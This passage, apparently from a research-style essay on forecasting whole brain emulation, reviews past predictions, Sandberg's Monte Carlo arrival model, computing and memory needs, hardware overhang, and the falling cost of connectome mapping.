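| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputer powerful enough for human intelligence | 2010 | Met a year late |
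| Kurzweil, 2005 | The same in a personal computer | 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | Failed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, slower trend | 10¹⁸ FLOPS for $1 billion | 2023 | Met |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, faster trend | 10²² FLOPS for $1 billion | 2022 | Failed |
| Markram, 2009 | Detailed, functional human brain | 2019 | Failed |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Complete functional simulation of the worm | 2014 (76%), 2020 (99.8%) | Failed |
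| Markram, 2013 | Human brain simulated at the level of cells | 2023 | Failed |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Mouse emulation | March 2028 | Pending |
| McIntyre, 2023 | Human upload | May 2028 | Pending |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human uploading | End of the 2030s | Pending |
| Itskov, by 2013 | Human uploading | 2045 | Pending |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation possible, if level 5 is enough | Before 2050 | Pending |
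| Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014 | Human emulation plausible | 2063 | Pending |

### Why the forecasts missed

Dalrymple knew exactly which data were missing but was wrong about how soon he could collect them, so his missed forecast can't be blamed on a belief that computing power was the main obstacle.

It fits Kurzweil only in part. He extrapolated brain scanning as well as computing, and claimed that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year. His weaker assumption, in the words of AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, was that the ability to model the brain "follows closely behind" the tools and data. Markram had supercomputers but only a tiny fraction of the wiring data he needed. All three expected measurements of real brains, or the understanding gained from them, to arrive much sooner than they did.

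Some sceptics have also given computing too much weight. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2014) argued that a slowdown in Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, had made the prospects for emulation substantially worse. But researchers had failed for decades to emulate the worm he was writing about, even though they had more than enough computing power.

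Bold promises can also attract money. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the Human Brain Project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Before he won the grant, Markram went from doubting that he would live to see a finished brain to promising one in ten years, though nobody can say whether the prospect of funding influenced him.

The record also makes forecasters look worse than they are, because people remember the bold predictions. In the same discussion as Dalrymple's forecast, another reader gave a 90% chance that nobody would have emulated the worm by 2015. That reader was right, but hardly anyone remembers the prediction. The failed forecasts also aren't independent of each other, since Dalrymple called himself "a disciple of Kurzweil".

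Timing matters even more than memory, because a prediction made in 2010 can have failed by now only if it gave a date within the next 16 years. Nearly every forecast that has come due was therefore optimistic. Kaufman wrote in 2011 that emulation was probably hundreds of years away, and BioEdge's *Mind the gap* reports that the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller has argued that uploading could take centuries. No reader will live to see either forecast proved right, though an early success could prove both wrong.

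The failures therefore provide little evidence about whether 2073 or 2125 is a reasonable date for a human emulation. They are more relevant to short forecasts by people who hope to do the work themselves. The closest current example is Schons's forecast of three to eight years for a fly or fish. Schons makes his forecast conditional on somebody first providing the $100 million, a condition Dalrymple left out of his percentages.

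## How does a model produce an arrival date?

A forecaster can also guess when each required technology will be ready and take the latest of those dates, because an emulation can't run until every part exists. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this for the human brain. He was unsure of every input, so he gave each one a range instead of a single value. A program then drew a random value from each range, calculated the arrival date, and repeated the process 100,000 times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible dates.

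### The inputs

Each scenario begins with a randomly drawn level of detail on the 2008 roadmap's scale. Sandberg centred the draws on roughly level 5, with a standard deviation of one level, so about two-thirds fall between levels 4 and 6. Level 5 covers ion channels and the voltages in separate compartments of each neuron. The level determines the computing power needed, *C*. The roadmap's figures for *C* are 10¹⁸ FLOPS at level 4 and 10²⁵ at level 6, so this draw alone can change the requirement ten-million-fold.

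The program then draws a computing budget, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold range within those limits is equally likely, so a third of the projects have less than $10 million to spend and a third have more than $100 million.

The program calculates what the budget will buy from a curve, *M(t)*, which gives the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. These curves rise steeply and then level off, which he thought realistic because physical limits must eventually slow improvement. He randomly resampled the data before each fit, so every scenario has its own curve. The hardware date is the first year in which the budget buys enough computing power to run one emulation at normal speed.

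The dates for scanning and neuroscience both depend on when research moves from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort. Sandberg assumed this would happen within 30 years after 2014, with every year equally likely. He guessed that scanning would then take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, based on the effort to sequence the human genome. For neuroscience, which here means turning a scan into a model that runs, he used a larger standard deviation of 30 years. He considered it the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until they know what kind of problem it is.

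In symbols:

T(hardware) = first year *t* in which M(t) × B ≥ C

T(scanning) = research start + scanning time

T(neuroscience) = research start + neuroscience time

T(emulation) = max[T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

### One scenario by hand

A single scenario takes a few lines of arithmetic. Recent prices are a better guide to the cost of computing than curves from 2014. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, prices a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS at about $40,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. The scenario below starts from *GATE*'s price in 2024 and assumes that this pace continues. The remaining values are invented but lie within Sandberg's ranges.

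| Input | Value drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 5 | 10²² FLOPS needed |
| Computing budget | $100 million | Hardware ready in 2044 |
| Research start | 2030 | |
| Scanning time | 12 years | Scanning ready in 2042 |
| Neuroscience time | 25 years | Neuroscience ready in 2055 |

In 2024, $100 million bought 2,500 chips, which together provide 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. A Level 5 emulation needs 4,000 times as much. That is 12 doublings, which take about 20 years and give a hardware date of 2044. The emulation arrives on the latest of three dates, 2044, 2042 and 2055. The 2055 date is for neuroscience, so cheaper computers would not bring the emulation forward.

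A different level of detail can change the bottleneck. At level 6, the computing power that the same budget buys must double 22 times, so hardware arrives last, in 2061. At level 4, $100 million already bought enough computing power in 2024, but the emulation still arrives in 2055.

The formula also assumes that scanning and neuroscience happen at the same time. If the modellers could start only after the scan was finished, the two durations would be added together, and the same draws would give 2030 + 12 + 25 = 2067. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons describes emulation as a pipeline with dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones, so Sandberg's formula is probably too optimistic about this overlap. Some overlap is still realistic, since researchers can develop models on small brains while others scale up the scanning.

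### The results

Among the scenarios in which emulation arrives, the median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives before 2040 in 2.4% of these scenarios, before 2053 in a quarter, and before 2080 in three-quarters.

An earlier version of the paper used computing data from the economist William Nordhaus, and Sandberg kept those results in an appendix. He also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential, which never levels off.

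| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter arrive by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half arrive by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three-quarters arrive by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Less often |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Less often |
| Emulation never arrives | 20% | 51% | None |

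The exponential curve gives the latest dates because it follows the average pace of the whole historical record, which is slower than the pace after 2000. Computers therefore take decades longer to become powerful enough. Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", but using this curve moves the median by 51 years, even though his assumptions about brains stay the same.

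### If it ever arrives

The 2064 median excludes the 20% of scenarios in which computing levels off before it is cheap enough for emulation. Sandberg says so explicitly, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a 50% probability of emulation by 2064 without mentioning the exclusion, and credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap.

Only 40% of all scenarios have produced an emulation by 2064. Since 80% of scenarios eventually succeed, half of all scenarios equals 62.5% of the successful ones (0.5 / 0.8). That is midway between the 50% reached in 2064 and the 75% reached in 2080, so the unconditional median is about 2072. The Metaculus forecasters, who also had to allow for emulation never arriving, gave a median of 2073. Some of them may well have read Sandberg's paper, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

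The rerun with the Nordhaus data has no median arrival date across all scenarios, because 51% of them never produce an emulation. By 2059, about 25% of all scenarios have produced one, compared with roughly 31% in the main run. The rerun looks five years more optimistic than the main run only because the scenarios with the slowest computing have dropped out.

The bottleneck shares must also describe only the scenarios that succeed, because they add up to about 100% without the failures. Every failure in the model is a failure of hardware, so hardware is the obstacle in 20% + (0.56 × 80%), or about 65%, of all scenarios in the main run. The same calculation gives 67% for the rerun. Hardware is therefore the obstacle about equally often with either set of data, even though its published shares are 56% and 32%.

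Even the 2072 date depends on the scientific problem having a solution. Sandberg left out the possibility that brains can't be computed or that scans can't capture what matters, because he saw no way to estimate it. Giving that possibility a 20% chance would reduce the share of scenarios that succeed to 64% and move the median to the early to mid-2080s. If the chance of a solution were instead 62%, the surveyed neuroscientists' figure for a preserved brain with recordings, just under 50% of scenarios would succeed, so there would be no median. But the survey question was about preserving an individual's memories, which is more than Sandberg's model requires.

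The economist Robin Hanson objected to the failures themselves. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a response to Sandberg's earlier version, he accepted that progress in computing could slow but found it "crazy implausible" that costs would soon stop falling forever. If they did, growing a brain in a womb would remain cheaper than computing one in a machine for ages to come. He also pointed out that a budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

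Hanson's point about the budget seems the stronger of the two. *GATE* does cap computing performance at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS per dollar, about 100,000 times that of its starting chip. At that cap, a level 5 emulation would eventually cost about $3 million and a level 6 emulation about $3 billion. Applying the cap to Sandberg's ranges would rule out somewhat more than a third of his scenarios, but mainly because he limits spending to $1 billion, whereas Schons budgets tens of billions for the first human emulation.

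Sandberg's long-run projections are extremely optimistic by comparison. His median curve reaches nearly 10²⁷ operations per second per dollar by 2100, hundreds of billions of times above the ceiling in *GATE*. The top of his 90% range is about 3 × 10⁵² per dollar. One of the physical limits he cites is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter, so to reach the top of that range, a dollar would have to buy some 300 kilograms of computer running at the limit.

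### How much computing does a human emulation need?

Sandberg took his computing requirements from the 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues have since estimated the requirements of a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses change in strength over short periods. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, builds on their data to estimate that emulating a human brain in real time would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, 98% of it for synapses. The roadmap's figure for level 5 is about 700 times higher.

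The newer figure is lower because it assumes far fewer compartments than the roadmap's 10¹⁵, or about 10,000 per neuron, not because of any discovery about brains. Nobody has shown that five per neuron are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly detailed models could need hundreds, and they still quote the roadmap's full range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS to show how uncertain the requirement is.

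Matching a brain's abilities might take much less computing power than emulating its workings. The LessWrong essay cites Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS for the brain's cognitive work, thousands of times less than the moderately detailed emulation requires.

Programmers can also avoid much of the computation. A straightforward simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times per second, even though neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times per second on average. The essay estimates that updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it cuts the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

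After that saving, memory becomes the limit. The essay assumes 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each, or 2.7 petabytes in total. It measures hardware in Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing the synapses alone takes about 34,000 chips. Adding long-term plasticity doubles the data per synapse, while storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses reduce the total. The final range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000.

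These figures are rough. An AI model wrote most of the appendix with the calculations, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still behaves correctly without its weakest synapses. Schons also estimates 20,000 GPUs, but his estimate and the essay's are both based largely on the 2025 report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

At $40,000 each, 20,000 chips cost $800 million before networking, buildings and electricity. The best-funded projects in Sandberg's range could therefore just about afford the hardware today, if a moderately detailed model is enough. A project with $1 million would have to wait for the price to fall 800-fold.

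That wait could be much longer than Sandberg's curves imply. He left memory out of the model because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power was. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the chips' memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their speed at the precisions relevant here doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years. Their prices doubled about every five years. If those trends continued, the cost of holding an emulation in memory would halve only about once a decade, and an 800-fold fall would take nearly a century. This is closer to a worst case, because a project could shorten the wait by buying hardware with more memory and less processing power.

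The hardware date also depends on how fast chips run brain simulations. The chip in the hand-worked scenario reaches 10¹⁵ FLOPS only on the dense matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Brain simulations involve scattered, irregular calculations, for which the LessWrong essay's figure is 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOPS, about 15 times less. Using that figure moves the scenario's hardware date from 2044 to 2051.

Still, Zanichelli and colleagues agree with Schons that missing data are now a more serious constraint than computing. This makes Sandberg's 56% for hardware look too high, at least for a first emulation with a large budget. Zanichelli and colleagues could not reliably estimate the computing needed to fit a model to data before it runs, and Sandberg's model doesn't include it.

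If hardware stops being the bottleneck, Sandberg's dates move earlier, because his scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience tend to finish sooner than those limited by hardware. His guesses for scanning and neuroscience therefore deserve closer scrutiny, since he had little need to defend them while hardware determined most of the dates.

### Hardware overhang

When hardware is ready first, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers work on the missing part. By the time the first emulation runs, there may be enough computing power for many more, a surplus called a hardware overhang. In the hand-worked scenario with the original chip speed, hardware is ready in 2044 and neuroscience in 2055. Computing gets about 90 times cheaper over those eleven years at the assumed pace, so a project that could have afforded one emulation in 2044 can start with about 90 in 2055. At the corrected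 chip speed, it can start with about six, though the arrival date is still 2055.

Sandberg measures the surplus by how many emulations $1 million of computing can run when the first one arrives. He chose $1 million because he thought an emulation would begin to compete economically with human workers at roughly that price. If hardware is the bottleneck, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the model then puts the cost of the first emulation between $1 million and $1 billion.

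When scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the overhang can be enormous. The most closely clustered half of those scenarios have an overhang below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. The largest values occur when brains turn out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after a long period of cheap computing. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these values are.

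Overhangs of billions of emulations depend heavily on the far end of Sandberg's computing curves. Under the ceiling in *GATE*, $1 million could never buy more than about 3,000 emulations at level 4, or even one at level 5. Reaching billions would require emulations to work with less detail than level 3, where a model represents the average activity of groups of neurons. Very few of Sandberg's draws are that low, so an overhang in the tens or thousands is much easier to defend.

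Some surplus already exists if it is measured by the world's total supply of chips. The LessWrong essay uses a projection that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If a finished brain model were available, those chips could run about 2,000 copies at 20,000 chips each, provided they did nothing else. Each copy would cost around $40,000 per hour to run. By Sandberg's measure, $1 million would buy only about a thousandth of an emulation, so the copies would be far too expensive to replace human workers.

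A project could also use spare hardware to run one emulation faster, but only up to a point. A simulated neuron needs updating every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 microseconds per step. The essay estimates that the neuron calculations take about 11 microseconds on a fleet of 20,000 chips, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times normal speed, they would have only 10 microseconds per step, less than the calculations alone require. A large overhang on present hardware would therefore mean many emulations thinking at roughly human speed.

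Which technology arrives last affects how much warning there is, as well as the number of copies. If hardware is last, emulations of smaller animals should give years of warning, while a late breakthrough in neuroscience could come as a surprise. If scanning is last, Sandberg expects that large numbers of emulations might be copied from a few scanned people.

The cost of electricity could reduce the overhang, but the model ignores it. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation uses far more energy than a biological brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production when he wrote.

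### Missing prerequisites

Sandberg's formula contains three dates, but a real project would depend on many more. Alstott's *Will We Hit a Wall?* (2014) argued that most forecasts of emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it requires. Those left out may include a bottleneck, a slow technology that holds up the rest. Such forecasts tend to be too early because adding a date to the list can only push the latest one back or leave it unchanged.

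Needing several technologies can greatly reduce the chance of emulation by a given date, even when no single one looks difficult. Suppose an emulation needs five technologies, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2060. If they are independent, the chance that all five are ready by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an even chance of having all five, each would need to be about 87% likely.

This delays the median more when the individual dates are more uncertain. If each date follows a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 15 years, the median for the latest of three is about 2072. For five it is about 2077, and for ten about 2082. Each added prerequisite delays the median by less than the one before. A forecast that leaves out several ordinary prerequisites may therefore be only a few years too early, but one that leaves out a prerequisite decades slower than the others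 could be far too early.

The 3% figure is too low because it assumes the five technologies are independent. The same money, tools and people affect many parts of the project, so the parts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government funds a large programme. Each technology has a 90% chance of being ready by 2060 with the programme and a 10% chance without it. Each is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of having all five is (0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.1⁵), or about 30%. If the five were perfectly correlated, it would be 50%.

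Sandberg's model includes some correlation because scanning and neuroscience research start at the same time. He suggested adding more, since better scans would speed up neuroscience, which would in turn improve the scans. The model doesn't link hardware to either.

Long lists of required technologies can also produce dates that are too late. Some technologies are substitutes, so a project needs only whichever is ready first. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy, for example, are alternative ways to image synapses. A forecaster who counted both as requirements would assume that the project had to wait for the slower one.

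Sandberg's list omits at least one serious candidate, a limit on spending for scanning. He set a limit for computers and noted that a better model might include one for scanning too. Schons's $100 billion estimate for the first human connectome is a hundred times Sandberg's largest computing budget. If nobody will pay that much, the scanning date depends on how quickly costs fall as well as on whether the method works.

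Alstott thought forecasters could identify bottlenecks even from imprecise estimates if they described the whole network of technologies in enough detail. He considered this useful because the arrival date depends on work on the bottleneck. In the hand-worked scenario, finishing the scanning ten years sooner would not bring the emulation any closer, while finishing the neuroscience a year sooner would bring it a year closer.

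### Guesses as inputs

Sandberg advised readers to take his predictions "with a great deal of salt". He says the model mostly combines prior probability distributions that are "the author's own guesses". Running it 100,000 times makes the calculation precise but adds no information about scanning or neuroscience. The model's advantage is that anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the date changes.

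We can use twelve years of experience to improve one input, the year research starts. Sandberg draws this year from a range of 2014 to 2044, with an average of 2029. No industrial effort to scan human brains has clearly begun, so the draws before 2026 now look wrong. Removing them moves the average start to 2035 and delays both scanning and neuroscience by about six years in a typical scenario.

Neuroscience time is much harder to update, and it may matter most. If work starts in 2035 and hardware is no obstacle, Schons's date in the late 2040s leaves about 13 years to scan a human brain and turn the scan into a working model. The neuroscientists' median of 2125 leaves 90 years, unless many of them expect the work to start much later or doubt that anyone will pay for it. Sandberg's range is wide enough to include both estimates, so we can't use his model to choose between them.

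## How fast is brain mapping getting cheaper?

Sandberg's model puts no limit on the cost of scanning a brain. Researchers have finished several more connectomes since he built it, so forecasters now have some real prices. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for a worm in the 1980s, and has recently cost about $100 per neuron for a fly or fish larva. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

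### From tissue to wiring diagram

To make most connectomes, technicians slice a chemically fixed brain and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Following the thinnest branches of neurons and finding the synapses requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) only a few tens of nanometres across, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Other laboratories use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its connections.

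Software then aligns the images and joins them into a solid block. Narrow gaps remain where blocks of tissue meet, and Google used a generative model to fill them in for the latest fly map, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The next step is tracing the cells. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a "flood-filling" network that starts at a single pixel and finds all the others in the same cell.

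The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one. Both errors corrupt the wiring diagram, so people scroll through the images and fix the mistakes, a step called proofreading. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, according to Asimov Press, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches.

People also traced the worm's neurons by hand, using coloured markers on photographic prints. The British laboratory that mapped the worm had bought a large computer for the job by 1971, but the biologist Gerry Rubin, then a student there, recalls that his colleagues took about two years to realise it was nowhere near powerful enough.

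### The maps finished so far

Researchers have completed whole-brain connectomes for only a few species, all of them tiny:

- The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten more worms since.
- A fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses, in 2023. It took 12 years, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*.
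- The brain of an adult female fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. The count of connections is in the title of Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*.
- The brain and nerve cord of another adult female fly, which teams led from Harvard and Princeton published in *Nature* in 2026, as Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.
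- The brain and nerve cord of an adult male fly, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, published in *Cell* in September.

The male fly's map is the largest so far by number of neurons, with 166,691 according to the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025). Januszewski and Jain report 125 million connections in it and International Business Times reports more than 300 million, probably because they define a connection differently.

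Nobody has finished mapping a vertebrate's brain. The zebrafish larva is closest, and Schons expected its full connectome in 2026. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a six-day-old larva with about 140,000 neurons. Researchers recorded its neurons' activity before slicing its brain. Proofreading the map is taking about 35 person-years, and the team is releasing drafts along the way. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still called the fully proofread map "upcoming". Harvard University has released images of a second larva, with 187,053 cell bodies, and researchers are proofreading its map collaboratively.

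The largest reconstruction of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the whole. MICrONS, the project that produced it, began in 2016 (New York Times, 2025). It cost $100 million and involved more than 150 researchers, according to GeekWire. The block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Proofreaders had made more than a million corrections by September 2024, but *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that some cells are much more complete than others. As of January 2025, they had cleaned up only about 1,700 axons, the long branches that carry a neuron's output.

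The main public effort to go further is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A Harvard-led team received a $33 million budget to image and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, though Zanichelli and colleagues think the work is continuing without NIH support. A team at the Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of other regions, using two 91-beam electron microscopes.

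### The price of one neuron

A budget of $1 billion allows about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons and just over a cent for each of a human's 86 billion. Schons rounds these to $10 and $0.01. Current prices are far higher. The $100 figure comes from small animals, and Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron for rodents.

From $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in about 2024 is a 165-fold fall in 38 years. That is 7.4 halvings, or one every 5.16 years. If the price kept halving at that pace, the wait for a cheaper price would be:

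years = 5.16 × log₂(price today / price needed)

| Target | Budget | Price needed per neuron | Starting from $100 | Starting from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | $1 billion | $10 | 17 years (2041) | 34 years (2058) |
| Human | $1 billion | $0.01 | 69 years (2093) | 86 years (2110) |
| Human | $10 billion | $0.10 | 51 years (2075) | 69 years (2093) |
| Human | $100 billion | $1 | 34 years (2058) | 51 years (2075) |

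The $1,000 column is more realistic for mammals, and even that excludes the cost of imaging. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by 17 years. But on this trend, even a project with $100 billion could not afford a human map before 2058, about a decade after Schons expects a working emulation. For his forecast to hold, costs would have to fall much faster than they have so far.

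He and his colleagues expect this. A chart in their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost falling towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. Falling from $100 to $1 in six years would mean halving every 11 months, nearly six times the historical pace.

### Why the trend line is weak

The five-year halving time comes from comparing the price per neuron for two very different animals. At $16,500 per neuron, the worm's 302 neurons cost about $5 million in total. The zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million, at least twice as much, for more than 450 times as many neurons. Better technology explains much of the lower price per neuron, but the zebrafish project also spreads fixed costs, such as buying microscopes and developing methods, over far more neurons.

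Mice also have more brain tissue per neuron than flies. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and 70 million neurons, or roughly 7,000 cubic micrometres per neuron. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that a mouse brain is 6,500 times larger than a fly's, which implies about 550 cubic micrometres per fly neuron. A laboratory that halved its cost per cubic millimetre three times and then switched from flies to mice could therefore still pay more per neuron.

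Another measure of progress is the human labour needed per neuron. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* estimates that researchers and volunteers spent 33 person-years proofreading the 2024 fly brain. At 2,000 hours per year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron. The 35 person-years for the zebrafish come to 30 minutes per neuron. On these figures, labour per neuron hardly changed between the two projects, though fish neurons may be harder to trace.

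Repeated maps of the same species would make a much better trend line. Schons expects further fly connectomes to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, or around $2 per neuron, if software does nearly all the proofreading.

### From $10 billion to $100 million

The research charity Wellcome published a detailed estimate for mapping a mouse brain in 2023. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, while proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. Payne's breakdown of the same report also includes $400 million a year for two years of segmentation, the automatic tracing of neurons.

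Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. That is hard to reconcile with Schons's figure of 40 hours per neuron, which would add up to 1.4 million person-years. His cost of $1,000 per neuron implies a total of $70 billion, more than three times Wellcome's upper figure. Wellcome presumably assumed much lighter proofreading. The estimates for imaging differ too, since Zanichelli and colleagues think a five-year scan would need 40 to 50 of the Allen Institute's microscopes.

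In January 2026, Schons wrote that there was a path to a map of a full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credited expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER.

Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper by letting light microscopes show finer detail. A light microscope can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue swells to 20 times its normal width, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. Researchers can also stain the swollen tissue to show receptors and other molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss.

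Imaging at the finest resolution is still slow. LICONN, a method that expands tissue about 16-fold, resolves details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. It imaged a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, so a five-year project would need about 75 microscopes. A faster system, ExA-SPIM, scanned entire expanded mouse brains in a day per colour, but its resolution of about 250 nanometres is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Its microscopes cost only $175,000 to $250,000, though, and Payne expects this type of system to eventually match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

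**Protein barcodes** are meant to prevent tracing errors. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, uses viruses to give neurons genes for random combinations of 18 proteins. Antibodies then reveal which proteins each neuron contains, so software can match two fragments of the same cell even across a gap in the tracing. Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. That is only one for every 267 neurons in a mouse, but enough to tell most neighbours apart. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that its labels are over 750 times more diverse than earlier multicolour methods.

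In the pilot study, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour. The study covered about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a 50,000th of the brain. Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold every year, and at that pace E11 Bio would reach a whole mouse brain in a little under five years. His target was the end of 2029.

**PATHFINDER**, which Google Research released in May 2025, makes corrections that people used to make. It proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and scores how much the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. It learned to do this from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Its developers have since trained a second model, MoGen, on 1,795 mouse axons to generate artificial ones. According to Google Research, experts couldn't tell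 these from real fragments. Adding millions of the artificial shapes to PATHFINDER's training made it faster and more accurate.

Automation has brought smaller savings on flies. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained software on past corrections and tested it on the male fly. They estimate that it would deliver 90% of the benefit of one part of the proofreading at a fifth of the cost. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, a task that would have taken one person four years, but this added only 1.3 percentage points to the share of connections captured.

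Applying the claimed savings to Wellcome's figures gives a total of roughly $120–370 million, which is slightly above $100 million even at the low end. Imaging would cost $20–30 million after a tenfold reduction, segmentation would cost $8–80 million if it becomes 10 to 100 times cheaper, as Payne expects, and proofreading would cost about $90–260 million after an 80-fold reduction. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which fits this range better.

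The 80-fold saving may also be an overestimate here. Schons reports that PATHFINDER makes it possible to proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, or 1/27 of Wellcome's estimate. Proofreading would then cost $260–780 million, and the total would be roughly $290–890 million.

All these totals assume that the savings combine, which nobody has yet shown. PATHFINDER was built for greyscale images from electron microscopes, but the cheap imaging in Payne's plan uses light microscopes and produces coloured images. If PATHFINDER worked less well on those, the project would have to rely on barcodes, whose only measured benefit so far is the eightfold gain in accuracy. Storage could be another obstacle. Payne notes that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion,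 so the software would have to compress them as they came off the microscope.

### Money spent and money promised

| Project | What it covers | Cost | Cost per neuron | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 neurons | About $5 million | $16,500 | Paid, by later estimates |
| Zebrafish larva | About 140,000 neurons, plus recordings | Over $10 million | Over $70 | Paid so far, unfinished |
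| MICrONS | 1 mm³ of mouse cortex, plus recordings | $100 million | About $830 | Paid, mostly not proofread |
| Harvard-led hippocampus project | 10 mm³ of mouse brain | $33 million | About $16–24 | Budgeted |
| Wellcome estimate, 2023 | Whole mouse brain | $8–22 billion | About $115–315 | Projected |
| Schons's estimate, 2026 | Whole mouse brain | $100 million | About $1.40 | Projected |

MICrONS, the only project to have spent a large sum on mapping a mammal's brain, mapped one cubic millimetre. Schons expects the same amount of money to cover about 500 cubic millimetres, fully proofread. The price per neuron would have to fall nearly 600-fold, though this slightly overstates the drop needed because MICrONS also paid for recordings of the neurons' activity and for tools that later projects can reuse.

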